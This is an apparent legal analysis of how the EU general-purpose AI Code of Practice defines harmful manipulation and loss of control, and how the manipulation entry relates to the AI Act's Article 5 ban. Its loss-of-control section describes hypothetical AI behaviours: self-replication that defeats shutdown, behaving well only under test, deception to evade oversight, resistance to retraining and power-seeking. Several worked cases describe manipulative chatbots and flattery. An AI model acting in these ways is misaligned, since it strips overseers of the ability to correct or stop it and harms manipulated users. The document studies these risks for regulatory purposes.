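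The glossary's definition of "deception" was probably written with loss of control in mind. The third draft had nearly the same definition and used the word in its entry on loss of control, where evading oversight is an obvious concern. Its manipulation entry referred instead to deceptive techniques as described in the Commission's guidelines. In the final version, the chairs replaced that reference with the word "deception", so the glossary's definition applies to the manipulation entry. This account is inferred from the drafts because the chairs did not explain the change.

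The part about oversight is still partly relevant to manipulation. A model that hides its abilities during testing misleads the people who decide whether to release it, and if the model is very capable, those people could reasonably count as high-stakes decision-makers. A signatory might therefore have to consider the same behaviour under both manipulation and loss of control.

### Influence that nobody planned

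A model may learn to flatter its users because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreeable ones. Over time, such a model might make millions of people more confident in opinions they already held. This arguably distorts the beliefs of a large population, but it is hard to identify a strategy behind the distortion.

Flattery of this kind falls outside the specified risk on the ordinary meaning of "strategic". The third draft's phrase "irrespective of the intention" is missing from the final text, but it concerned the firms that build or deploy an AI system, and it was removed along with the whole guide to Article 5. Its removal is therefore weak evidence that intention now matters for what a model picks up in training.

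The answer changes when someone uses the flattery for a purpose. A company might find that flattery keeps users talking and train the model to flatter more, or a political group might build a companion chatbot on the model to win users over to its cause. In both cases, the model's learned tendency to flatter makes the plan effective. The answer would also change if the model itself flattered people to get something from them. A signatory that finds strong flattery in its tests therefore has good reason to include it in its analysis of manipulation, even if it concludes that flattery alone does not meet the definition.

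Flattery that has no such purpose may still belong on the signatory's own list of risks, under public mental health or democratic processes. Appendix 1.3 also lists tendencies to produce misinformation and to obscure sources of information, neither of which requires a plan.

### Accurate arguments sent to a million people

Suppose a campaign group uses a new model to write unusually persuasive arguments for one side of a referendum. Every statement in them is accurate, and the group sends them to a million people.

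The case easily meets several parts of the definition. A million people is more than the population of Luxembourg or Malta, so it is hard to deny that the target is a large population. The group also has a strategy. The definition lists persuasion separately from deception, so accurate persuasion can still be covered.

The difficulty is "distortion". If it means any change from what people would otherwise have believed, the campaign distorts beliefs whenever it works, but so does every successful public-health leaflet. This reading also makes "harmful" in the heading almost meaningless. It is better to read distortion as interference with people's ability to judge for themselves. Truthful messages can do this too, for instance by leaving out facts that would change the picture or by playing on a person's known fears. The details of the campaign then matter a good deal:

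- **Everyone receives the same signed text.** This is ordinary campaigning, only better written. Readers know who is trying to persuade them and can look for the other side's reply. Distortion is hard to make out.
- **The model selects true facts to alarm each recipient.** It uses what the group knows about them and leaves out whatever might reassure them. This is personalised targeting, and the recipients cannot easily tell what they are missing. The case for distortion is fairly strong.
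- **The messages appear to come from neighbours.** The arguments are accurate, but recipients form a false belief about who is speaking. If the model plays the neighbour, this probably meets the glossary's definition of deception.
- **The group picks recipients by religion and tries to keep them from voting.** The entry's words about protected characteristics and democratic processes apply directly, even if every sentence is true.

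The Chapter does not determine whether the campaign is lawful in any of these cases. The signatory has to assess the risk from its model, and the campaign is one way that risk might arise. The signatory also has to consider what the new model added. If a much older model could have written equally persuasive messages, the campaign is weak evidence of a systemic risk.

Truthfulness therefore affects how serious a signatory finds the risk from persuasion more than whether it must examine that risk. Writing a persuasive, honest argument takes largely the same ability as writing propaganda. The chairs acknowledged in the second and third drafts that many of the listed capabilities also have beneficial uses. In Appendix 1.1, the final Chapter lists freedom of expression among the interests at risk, which is another reason not to treat all effective political speech as distortion.

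### Criticism of the wording

The European Partnership for Democracy, a non-profit network, thought the entry too vague about elections. Its *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomed the references to harmful manipulation and democratic processes but asked for the Code to name concrete threats. It proposed a separate category for civic discourse and electoral processes, modelled on the Digital Services Act, and asked for the manipulation entry to mention disinformation, targeted political advertising, and influence operations that use faked video or synthetic voices.

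The existing wording already covers many threats to elections. Personalised messages or synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting distort behaviour, and fabricated news about candidates distorts beliefs. Forged election records could deceive the public or the officials who certify a result. Naming these threats would give signatories more certainty without extending the definition much. It would also make them compulsory under the glossary's rule on "including", so a signatory could no longer leave elections out of an otherwise thorough-looking assessment of manipulation.

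The definition of harmful manipulation does not cover two of the European Partnership for Democracy's other concerns, that models might marginalise some voices by repeating society's biases and that governments might use models without explaining how they reach decisions. Both could damage democracy, but neither requires a strategy to distort anyone's beliefs. The organisation also wrote that risks to democracy appear only in Appendix 1.4. This overlooks the wider list in Appendix 1.1, which includes them, although items on that list are not compulsory and a separate category would be.

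The organisation also complained that the Article 5 ban sets too strict a standard for proving significant harm and a direct causal link. The definition of harmful manipulation in the third draft of the Code would have created much of the same difficulty. The final wording is closer to what the critics wanted on this point.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, made a different objection four months before the final text. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that tying the whole list of risks to novel capabilities made it too narrow. A widely used model can make an existing harm much worse through scale alone. Applied to manipulation, this means the Code may neglect crude propaganda that a merely adequate model can produce in enormous quantities.

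This criticism is fair, but the chairs could not have removed the condition, because it comes from Article 3(65). CDT thought the chairs had read it too strictly, since under the Act systemic risks also increase with a model's reach. The final Chapter gives reach some weight as a contributing characteristic and lists the number of users as a source of risk in Appendix 1.3. CDT's objection is stronger for risks on the wider list, since providers must assess manipulation in any case.

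In July 2025, CCIA Europe and Meta complained about the Code as a whole. Cohen's account of manipulation could support a more specific objection, that this entry is too broad. If manipulation requires hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, open and honest persuasion is not manipulation, and a definition that lists "persuasion" without qualification covers too much. A provider could reasonably worry about having to treat its model's skill at explaining and arguing as a hazard.

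The text offers some protection against this. In the entry, persuasion is a means, and a signatory must also find distortion, a qualifying target and a systemic impact before it can conclude that the specified risk is present. The recital on proportionality also ties the depth of scrutiny to the size of the risk. A provider whose model is persuasive but adds little to what propagandists can already do should be able to say so in a fairly short analysis. It would have more reason to complain if the AI Office began treating persuasiveness itself as the harm. The wording could rule this out more clearly, and a sentence on legitimate persuasion in the Commission's guidance would help.

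## What the definition of loss of control covers

Appendix 1.4 describes loss of control as the risk of people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists eight things from which such a risk "may emerge" (Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Chapter). The wording leaves open how reliable control has to be, how long a loss must last and whose control counts.

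### An outcome and its possible causes

Whether a case fits the definition depends on what people can still do with the model, regardless of the motives of the model or its maker. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running whatever happens. The agent copies itself to other servers as a backup, and these copies restart the original whenever an engineer shuts it down. If the engineers cannot reliably stop the agent, they have lost control of it, even though nobody planned this and whether or not the agent wants to survive.

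A definition based on the outcome is easier to apply, because testers can check whether a shutdown command works far more easily than they can determine a model's goals. It also covers loss of control that someone causes deliberately, for example by training a model to ignore its operators, as well as loss of control that no one intended. The European Commission's first draft was explicit about this range. It gave misalignment as an example of an unintentional risk and allowed for cases in which "no clear actor can be identified". The final Chapter has no such passage, but its definition still covers these cases.

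The Chapter explains only two of the eight causes, self-reasoning and deception. The table below describes the other six according to ordinary usage, and its last column gives examples.

| Possible cause | What it means | How people could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The model pursues something other than what people want | Instructions no longer produce the intended result |
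| Self-reasoning | The model can reason about itself and its surroundings, including whether someone is testing it | It behaves well only under test, so people overestimate their control |
| Self-replication | The model makes working copies of itself | Stopping one copy leaves others running |
| Self-improvement | The model increases its own capabilities | Safeguards built for a weaker version stop working |
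| Deception | The model systematically produces false beliefs, for example to evade oversight | People do not step in because they see no problem |
| Resistance to goal modification | The model works against attempts to change its goals | Retraining fails, or only appears to succeed |
| Power-seeking behaviour | The model acquires money, access or computing power beyond what its task requires | It can keep running after its operator cuts it off |
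| Autonomously creating or improving AI | The model builds or trains other AI without human direction | People no longer understand or supervise what comes next |

None of these is a loss of control by itself. For instance, a model may be able to copy itself but still stop every copy when told to.

The entry on loss of control introduces its eight causes with "may emerge from", whereas the manipulation entry uses "includes", which introduces a compulsory minimum. Read strictly, the loss of control entry therefore does not oblige a signatory to examine all eight causes, though the signatory cannot treat the list as complete either. In practice, a signatory would still need a good reason to ignore any of them, because each has a counterpart among the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3.

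People could also lose control in ways that are not on the list. A power company might come to depend on a model so heavily that switching it off would black out a region. It is debatable whether the operators would then have lost the "ability" to shut the model down, since they would still have the switch but could hardly use it. Judging ability by what the operators can do in practice seems to suit the Chapter's purpose better than judging it by whether the switch works. But companies can become just as dependent on ordinary software, so a provider might reply that this risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

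### Power-seeking, with and without quotation marks

Appendix 1.3 puts "power-seeking" in quotation marks in its list of model propensities, but the definition refers to power-seeking behaviour without them. Writers often use quotation marks to show that they don't fully endorse a word, and the drafters used them for several terms that might seem to give a model human motives. "Goal-pursuing" and "colluding" have had them since the first draft, and the second draft's entry on loss of control also used them for "deceive".

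The chairs did not explain the difference. They may have thought that "behaviour" made the quotation marks unnecessary, because it refers to what a model does. The word "deception" also lost its quotation marks, presumably because the glossary now defines it. Neither change should affect an assessment much, because a model that collects passwords it does not need is a problem for its provider whether or not "power-seeking" accurately describes the model's psychology.

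Appendix 1.3 also refers to *harmful* resistance to goal modification, while the definition refers to resistance of any kind. The broader wording does not make desirable resistance count as loss of control. For example, a model that refuses when a user tries to talk it out of its safety rules is doing what its provider wants. The definition's wording includes this refusal as a possible cause of loss of control, but the refusal does not produce that outcome because it does not reduce the provider's ability to direct the model.

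### From oversight back to control

The first draft contained a single line about the "inability to control powerful autonomous" general-purpose models. It did not specify what harm a loss of control might cause.

In the second draft, the chairs renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and described it as an inability to oversee and control such AI. They added threats to public safety and the realisation of other systemic risks as consequences. Their examples were automated AI research, the evasion of human oversight and the tendency to "deceive". The third draft restored the name "loss of control".

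Three of these elements are missing from the final definition:

- **Autonomy.** The entry no longer requires an autonomous model, although autonomy remains a source of risk in Appendix 1.3. A model that only answers questions could count if its provider could no longer correct it, perhaps because retraining had merely taught it to hide the fault.
- **Oversight.** To oversee a model is to watch and understand it, while to control it is to be able to act on it. A company may be unable to follow its model's reasoning and still be able to switch it off at any time. The second draft covered that situation fairly comfortably, but the final definition does not unless the lack of insight makes control unreliable. It often will, since people who cannot see a problem do not know when to intervene.
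- **Consequences.** The final entry does not mention public safety or any other harm. This is the largest gap in the text.

### How serious a loss has to be

The entries on cyber offence and manipulation include some measure of scale, such as "large-scale" attacks or "large populations", but the entry on loss of control does not. Read on its own, it would cover an experimental model that ignored a stop command for ten seconds on an isolated computer.

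In cases of doubt, Recital 9 of the Chapter refers signatories to the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk in Articles 3(2) and 3(65), which provide the missing measure. Under these definitions, the ten-second failure is not a systemic risk, because it could not have a significant impact on the Union market or spread at scale. The recital's rule, like the list of risks, was already in the first draft, and the chairs added the requirement of good faith in the second.

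A small failure may still be important evidence. A model that ignores a stop command in a harmless setting might do the same in a harmful one, and the failure helps a signatory estimate how probable that is. A provider that treated severity as part of the definition and then discarded every small failure would be misusing the recital, which helps determine the size of a risk that signatories have already agreed to assess.

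The definition's wording leaves it unclear whether people must lose all three abilities (to direct, modify and shut down a model) or only one. If losing one is enough, a model that sometimes misunderstands its instructions might already count as out of control. If all three must be lost, a model that nobody can direct or modify would count as under control as long as somebody could shut it down, even if it did great damage first. It seems best to treat the loss of any one ability as relevant and weigh it by its severity. Losing the ability to shut a model down is usually the worst case, because people rely on shutdown when they can't direct or modify the model.

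The word "reliably" raises a similar problem. The Chapter gives no figure, and no provider can direct a language model with complete reliability today. A shutdown command that works 99% of the time may be good enough for one agent that drafts e-mails. A provider running 10,000 agents, however, should expect the command to fail for about 100 of them, which is plainly too many if those agents can reach a payment system. The required reliability therefore depends on what the model can do and how many copies are running.

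The definition should cover a new model that its provider never reliably controlled. Because "losing" implies that people once had the ability, the provider could try to argue that it had no control to lose. But that reading would defeat the purpose of the entry, and Recital 9 calls for a purposive reading.

### Temporary and partial losses

The definition covers temporary as well as permanent loss of control, such as when operators cannot shut down an agent for six hours because it evades them. Damage that is hard to reverse is a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, not a condition for it. An agent that spent those six hours inside a bank's payment system could still do lasting damage, even if the operators then recovered the model completely.

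The 2025 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Chapter's definition also covers losses of control that people can reverse, but the Report's more clearly covers several systems acting together.

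A loss can also be partial, for instance when engineers can stop most copies of a model but not all of them, or can stop the model but not correct it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research analyse loss of control by degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written to help governments prepare. This approach suits the Chapter because Signatories have to define measurable risk tiers for loss of control, which they can hardly do if they treat control as all or nothing.

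### More than one model

The entry refers to "a model", which under the glossary normally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A signatory therefore cannot limit its analysis to the best-protected version. It also seems reasonable to include many copies of one version working together.

The definition is harder to apply when models from different providers interact. Suppose several banks use trading agents built on different models, and the agents react to one another so quickly that they cause a crash. Each bank can still direct, retrain and switch off its own agent, so nobody has literally lost control of a model, even though the market is beyond anyone's control. Appendix 1.3 lists interactions with other AI, collusion and poor coordination among the sources of systemic risk, so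 a signatory has to consider such cases. It could count them as loss of control when the interaction makes its own model hard to steer or stop. Otherwise they may fit better on the signatory's own list of risks, for which Appendix 1.1 gives economic security as an example.

The glossary limits "model" to general-purpose models with systemic risk unless the word "AI" comes before it. The outcome in the entry therefore concerns control over one of these models, while the last cause covers the creation of "AI models or AI systems" of any kind. If a general-purpose model with systemic risk built a small, specialised program that spread across the internet, people might lose control of the program but not of the model that built it. A literal reading could exclude this case, but a purposive reading would include it because the danger comes from the model's ability to build such programs.

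A provider may also have to consider the software around the model. An agent's off-switch is often in that software, which a customer may operate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on how well the Chapter works for agents, notes that providers have to evaluate their models in ways that bring out their practical capabilities, including as part of a larger system. Testing whether the model alone obeys a stop command would therefore provide little evidence about an agent that can open new accounts and start new processes.

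### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If a provider publishes the weights, people can copy them to any number of computers, and the provider cannot recall the copies, update them or shut them down.

If "humans" in the definition means the people at the company that made the model, every open-weight release counts as a loss of control. The company could direct, modify, and shut down the model before publication, but can do none of these reliably afterwards.

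This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Chapter. Under Commitment 6, signatories protect a model against theft until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. The commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Measure 3.5 mentions public release as a way to give outside evaluators access. These provisions treat open release as a legitimate choice, which would make little sense if open release always caused one of the four specified risks.

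The word "humans" in the definition is better read as whoever is running the model. Someone who downloads a copy can give it instructions, retrain it and delete it, so the model is still under human control even if that person uses it for fraud. The same applies to a thief who steals the weights of a closed model. But if a model transfers its own weights to a server that nobody supervises, people have lost control on either reading.

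Open release can still make the risk more serious. Suppose a provider learns a month after release that its model tends to copy itself whenever it has access to rented servers. The provider could cut off access to a closed model and retrain it, but with an open model it can only publish a warning and a corrected version, and some people will keep using the old one. A person might also remove the safeguards and tell the model to spread. If the model then earned money to rent its own servers, people might soon be unable to stop it.

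A signatory should therefore examine loss of control especially thoroughly before it publishes weights. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a response to an unacceptable risk, but the signatory cannot take back copies that others already have. Measure 5.1 includes a more useful precaution, which is to hold back the weights at first and widen access gradually.

### Critics who doubt the risk

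In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, said that loss of control as the draft defined it was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It dismissed most of the research cited in support as the work of companies that profit when their models seem powerful. It also complained that this research described models in human terms and that outsiders could not check the systems tested.

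Hugging Face's practical objection was that developers had no scientifically established way to show that they had assessed the risk properly. It argued that large companies could produce results on roughly the right subject, but small and open developers could not, because they rely on shared and verifiable methods. It proposed moving loss of control to the optional list at least until the Code's next review, which it expected in two years. In its comments on the first draft, it had warned that categories like loss of control would take effort away from risks with better evidence behind them.

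The chairs kept the entry, but their new wording partly answers the objection, because testers can try to redirect, retrain or stop a model and record what happens. Hugging Face still has a point, since small failures in a laboratory are limited evidence about a disaster that has never occurred. But its judgment of how plausible the risk is carries less weight now, because it dates from March 2025 and concerns much less capable models than those of late 2026.

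*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a more recent review, is also sceptical but less dismissive. It finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and warns that overestimating them could distract regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. It still supports continuing to monitor the components that could make such scenarios possible, especially as models become more autonomous. The Chapter already requires something similar, because a signatory must assess the risk but may conclude that it is small.

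The review also recommends separating misuse from control problems that arise within the model itself. The Chapter's definition covers loss of control whatever the cause, so it does not make this distinction. Signatories can easily make it in their own risk scenarios, and they have good reason to, because a safeguard against saboteurs may not protect against a model that has learned to mislead its operators.

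### Supporters and the international sources

Supporters value the entry on loss of control partly because it is compulsory. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the four named risks as an advance on earlier practice because companies must now consider specific types of risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the Code's third draft and includes loss of control among its four risks. The sample suggests that a company can plan for the risk, but it is not evidence that anyone can measure the risk well.

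Supporters can find some support in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk and also refers to unintended issues of control.

Supporters can also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of AI rules, drew on that report and on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting, to define loss of control. Its definition covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, which is very close to the Chapter's three abilities. It also includes systems that resist oversight or repeatedly improve themselves. The study therefore counts some things as loss of control that the Chapter lists only as possible causes.

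The Report's support for the Chapter is not fully independent, because the Report's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. Public bodies also disagree on how much priority the risk deserves. According to the October 2026 review, South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States focuses on risks such as weapons and cybersecurity.

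### Whether the risk meets Article 3(65)

Legal writers have focused on the Act's concept of systemic risk, on which the entry depends. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain category. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* similarly criticises the Act for treating a contested idea as settled and for not engaging with alignment, control or corrigibility (how readily a model accepts correction). This criticism is slightly overstated, given the wording of recital 110, but the Act does not define any of these terms. The Chapter goes further than the Act, since its references to modifying a model and to resistance to goal modification concern much the same thing as corrigibility.

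*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the drafting over whether systemic risk should mainly cover extreme dangers or give equal weight to other risks. It describes the result as a compromise, though the compulsory list consists largely of traditional AI safety concerns. That explains why loss of control is on the list but does not show that it meets the legal test.

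According to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the Act's vague definition of systemic risk can be read in two ways, and it is particularly difficult to determine where a risk originates and how far it affects the internal market. Both difficulties arise with loss of control.

The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, yet several of the listed causes are propensities, such as misalignment, that weak models can also have. On the strict reading that CDT attributed to the chairs, misalignment alone would not qualify. Loss of control itself fits the requirement better, because a model needs considerable capability to resist its operators successfully. The study of AI rules similarly treats loss of control as inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities, but it adopted this as a rule for sorting legislation and did not test it.

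The effect on the market is harder to establish. Article 3(65) covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. If the sceptics are right that the scenarios are barely plausible, a provider that has not signed the Code could argue that the harm is not reasonably foreseeable. The legal question would then depend largely on evidence about what models can do. Signatories would find that argument much harder to make because they have accepted the precautionary principle.

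## How the manipulation risk differs from the Article 5 ban

Apart from the duty to assess systemic risks, the AI Act makes it illegal to sell or use certain manipulative AI systems, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b). The Chapter's entry on harmful manipulation also concerns distortion and deception, but it commits a signatory to find out what its model could do to people's behaviour or beliefs, and to keep that risk acceptable. A single incident may fall under both rules, only one of them, or neither.

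### What Article 5(1)(a) and (b) prohibit

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The text of both points appears in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Point (a) applies only if all of these elements are present:

- **A system on the market or in use.** Someone places an AI system on the Union market, puts it into service or uses it.
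- **A prohibited technique.** The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", such as images too brief to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- **Material distortion.** The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
- **An impaired decision.** It works by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and people decide something they otherwise would not have.
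- **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups the same elements into four conditions that must all be met. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a fifth condition, a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

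The words "or the effect" matter most for AI that learns its own methods, because a regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended to distort behaviour. The Commission's original proposal did not include these words and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, would have banned only subliminal techniques in systems intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments led to the ban also covering manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended effects.

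Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not use a hidden or deceptive technique or impair people's ability to make an informed decision. One example is an AI toy that openly dares children to try riskier and riskier stunts.

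These grounds differ from the "protected characteristics" in the Chapter's entry. Debt or poverty can count under point (b), although neither is usually a protected characteristic, while sexual orientation usually is one but does not count under point (b).

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 appears to have left points (a) and (b) of Article 5 unchanged. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law-firm note, reports two new prohibitions in the article that apply from 2 December 2026. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, lists them as points (ba) and (bb) and describes them as the article's first expansion. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. Both bans concern what a system depicts, so they do not extend the rules on manipulation.

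### The two rules side by side

| | Harmful manipulation in the Chapter | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI systems of any kind |
| **Legal effect** | Commitment to assess the risk and keep it acceptable | Prohibition |
| **Who is bound** | Signatories (other providers have only the general duty in Article 55) | Providers and deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally |
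| **Starting point** | During development, before release | When someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it |
| **What is distorted** | Behaviour or beliefs | Behaviour |
| **Scale** | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | One person is enough |
| **Harm threshold** | None in the entry, but Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the Union market | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
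| **Role of intent** | The distortion must be "strategic" | Not required, since an effect is enough |
| **Who enforces** | AI Office | National market surveillance authorities, with a role for the AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |

The difference over beliefs is a little less sharp than the table suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines extend subliminal influence to the way people form values and opinions, a criterion the Forum considers highly subjective and difficult to apply. But point (a) of the ban still requires a distortion of behaviour, whereas under the Chapter a changed belief can be enough by itself.

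The 3% fine applies to breaches of the Act's duties on general-purpose models, because the Code has no fines of its own. For both fines, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €300 million for failing to assess its model properly and up to €700 million for selling a prohibited system.

The European Commission says the Article 5 bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines, whereas signatories agree to interpret the Chapter in light of its purpose. A borderline case of distortion is therefore more likely to fall under the Chapter than under Article 5.

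### Four cases

A companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, might learn that one lonely user spends more after an argument. It then stages quarrels and sells him virtual gifts to make up, until his savings are gone. Article 5(1)(a) probably applies, but the Chapter's entry does not. The staged quarrels manipulate him into purchases he would not otherwise have made, and losing his savings is significant financial harm. If the quarrels had cost him only an extra €15 a month, Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply, because the harm would not be significant.

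Point (b) would not cover this user just because he is lonely. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that exploiting a vulnerability outside the listed grounds can fall only under point (a). Point (b) might apply if he were a child or deep in debt.

The case falls outside the Chapter because one ordinary user is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. If the model behind the app treated a million users this way, its provider would have good reason to examine the behaviour as harmful manipulation. The provider would also have to consider whether much weaker models could stage the same quarrels. They quite possibly could, in which case the risk might not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

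In the second case, a group outside the Union uses a frontier model to run thousands of false local personas that argue with voters in private messages before an election. The Chapter's entry on harmful manipulation clearly applies, because the campaign is strategic, hidden and aimed at a large population, but it is doubtful whether the Article 5 ban does. A signatory has to consider such a use of its model before anyone attempts it.

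Article 5 can apply to the group even though it is outside the Union. The Act also covers deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the Union, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The personas are deceptive, and getting people to vote differently changes their behaviour.

Whether the ban applies here depends on whether there is significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum sorts the relevant harms into physical, psychological, and financial or economic, and being talked out of voting does not fit easily into any of these categories. Comparing the ban with data-protection law, it observes that political profiling may have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the personas incited violence against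 a minority.

A government that ran such a campaign might also claim the exemption in Article 2(3) for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But that exemption applies to systems, not models, so a signatory could not rely on it to leave state-run campaigns out of its model's assessment.

The third case is a widely used chatbot that unintentionally learned in training to flatter users, which makes millions of them more certain of their opinions. **Neither rule normally applies.** The Chapter's entry on harmful manipulation covers only "strategic" distortion, and nobody planned the flattery. The Article 5 ban doesn't apply because greater certainty in an opinion is neither distorted behaviour nor significant harm.

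Lack of intent alone would not exempt the chatbot from the Article 5 ban. The European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without its provider intending it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely.

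If the chatbot keeps praising a user's plan to stop taking essential medicine and the user becomes seriously ill, point (a) might apply, especially if the provider knew about the flattery and did nothing. The Chapter's entry still would not apply. Intent therefore arguably matters more under the Chapter than under the ban, although the ban might be expected to depend more on intent because it carries heavier fines.

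Finally, suppose a lobbying firm invents a medical expert with a synthetic voice and uses this persona for several weeks to persuade one health minister to withdraw a medicine. Both rules probably apply. The minister is a high-stakes decision-maker under the Chapter and "a person" under Article 5. The deception leads him to make a decision he would not otherwise have made, and the harm to patients counts because point (a) includes harm to other people.

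Whether the ban applies depends on what the firm wants from the minister. If it wants him to bring forward a routine meeting, significant harm is unlikely and only the Chapter's entry remains relevant. If its request is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, the ban could apply even if the minister saw through the persona in time, because the firm's objective was to distort his behaviour and the harm doesn't have to occur. Under the Chapter, the signatory would have to consider what its model added. A skilled impostor could attempt the same deception by telephone, but a frontier model might let a small firm keep up a convincing persona for weeks.

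### When one company supplies both the model and the system

OpenAI develops models and runs ChatGPT, so it has to comply with the rules for both. The Chapter covers its most advanced models, and Article 5 covers the chatbot. A company that only supplies a model is in a different position, because the ban does not mention models.

A company may find it hard to show that it supplies only a model. The European Commission counts access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a provider's servers, as a way of placing an AI system on the market. A provider that sells API access and adds its own filters and tools might therefore have supplied a system.

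The European Commission's guidelines discuss general-purpose AI systems, such as a multipurpose chatbot, rather than the models inside them. The Commission says providers should not market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects providers to build in effective, verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harm and misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. Providers should also rule out prohibited uses in their terms and give customers suitable instructions.

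These responsibilities continue after the sale. A provider that learns of prohibited misuse is expected to act, and a provider that runs the service itself is more likely to learn of it. Any monitoring must stop short of general surveillance of customers. Customers should not bypass the safeguards. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

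For a signatory, the two sets of rules interact in several ways:

- **Test results become evidence of what the provider could foresee.** If a signatory's tests show that its model pressures vulnerable people, and it puts the model into a chatbot without safeguards, it can hardly claim later that nobody could have predicted the harm.
- **Safeguards in the chatbot count differently.** A good filter may keep the chatbot within Article 5. But the Chapter also concerns versions of the model with few or no safeguards, so the filter does not remove the need to assess them.
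- **An acceptable risk is not a defence.** A signatory may reasonably conclude that its model poses little risk to large populations. The model could still drive one user to financial ruin through a companion app.
- **Tests before release are mostly exempt from the ban.** Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A signatory can therefore study how well its model manipulates volunteers, but the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

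Article 2(12) exempts many free and open-source systems from the Act, but not those that fall under the Article 5 ban.

Responsibility is harder to assign when someone other than the provider removes a model's safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which concerned the bans then under negotiation, argued that whoever removed the safeguards and misused the model should be liable. It also argued that Article 5 should apply to the newly created system and not to the provider of the underlying model.

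This division makes sense for a ban, and the same reasoning applies to manipulation. But it would not relieve a signatory of its duties under the Chapter, because Appendix 1.3 lists a model's vulnerability to the removal of its guardrails among the sources of systemic risk. A provider that is not to blame for a prohibited app might still have to explain to the AI Office why its model was so easy to turn into one.

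The same supervisor may also oversee both the company's model and its chatbot. National authorities normally enforce Article 5, but in the 2024 text of the Act, Article 75(1) gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that a provider builds on its own model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expands the AI Office's enforcement role. Officials who have read a company's Model Report could therefore also investigate its chatbot.

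A company that assesses a model badly and also sells a manipulative chatbot could in principle be fined for each. The European Commission says that when one prohibited practice breaches several provisions, authorities should respect the rule against punishing the same conduct twice. But the bad assessment and the sale are arguably different conduct, so the rule may not protect the company.

### Why loss of control has no counterpart in Article 5

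Article 5 covers manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance, which are all things that someone does to other people with an AI system. Loss of control is an outcome that hardly any company would want. To ban systems that might cause it, legislators would have had to decide how likely it must be before a product becomes illegal, and nobody can yet measure that probability well. A duty to assess and reduce the risk seems more workable.

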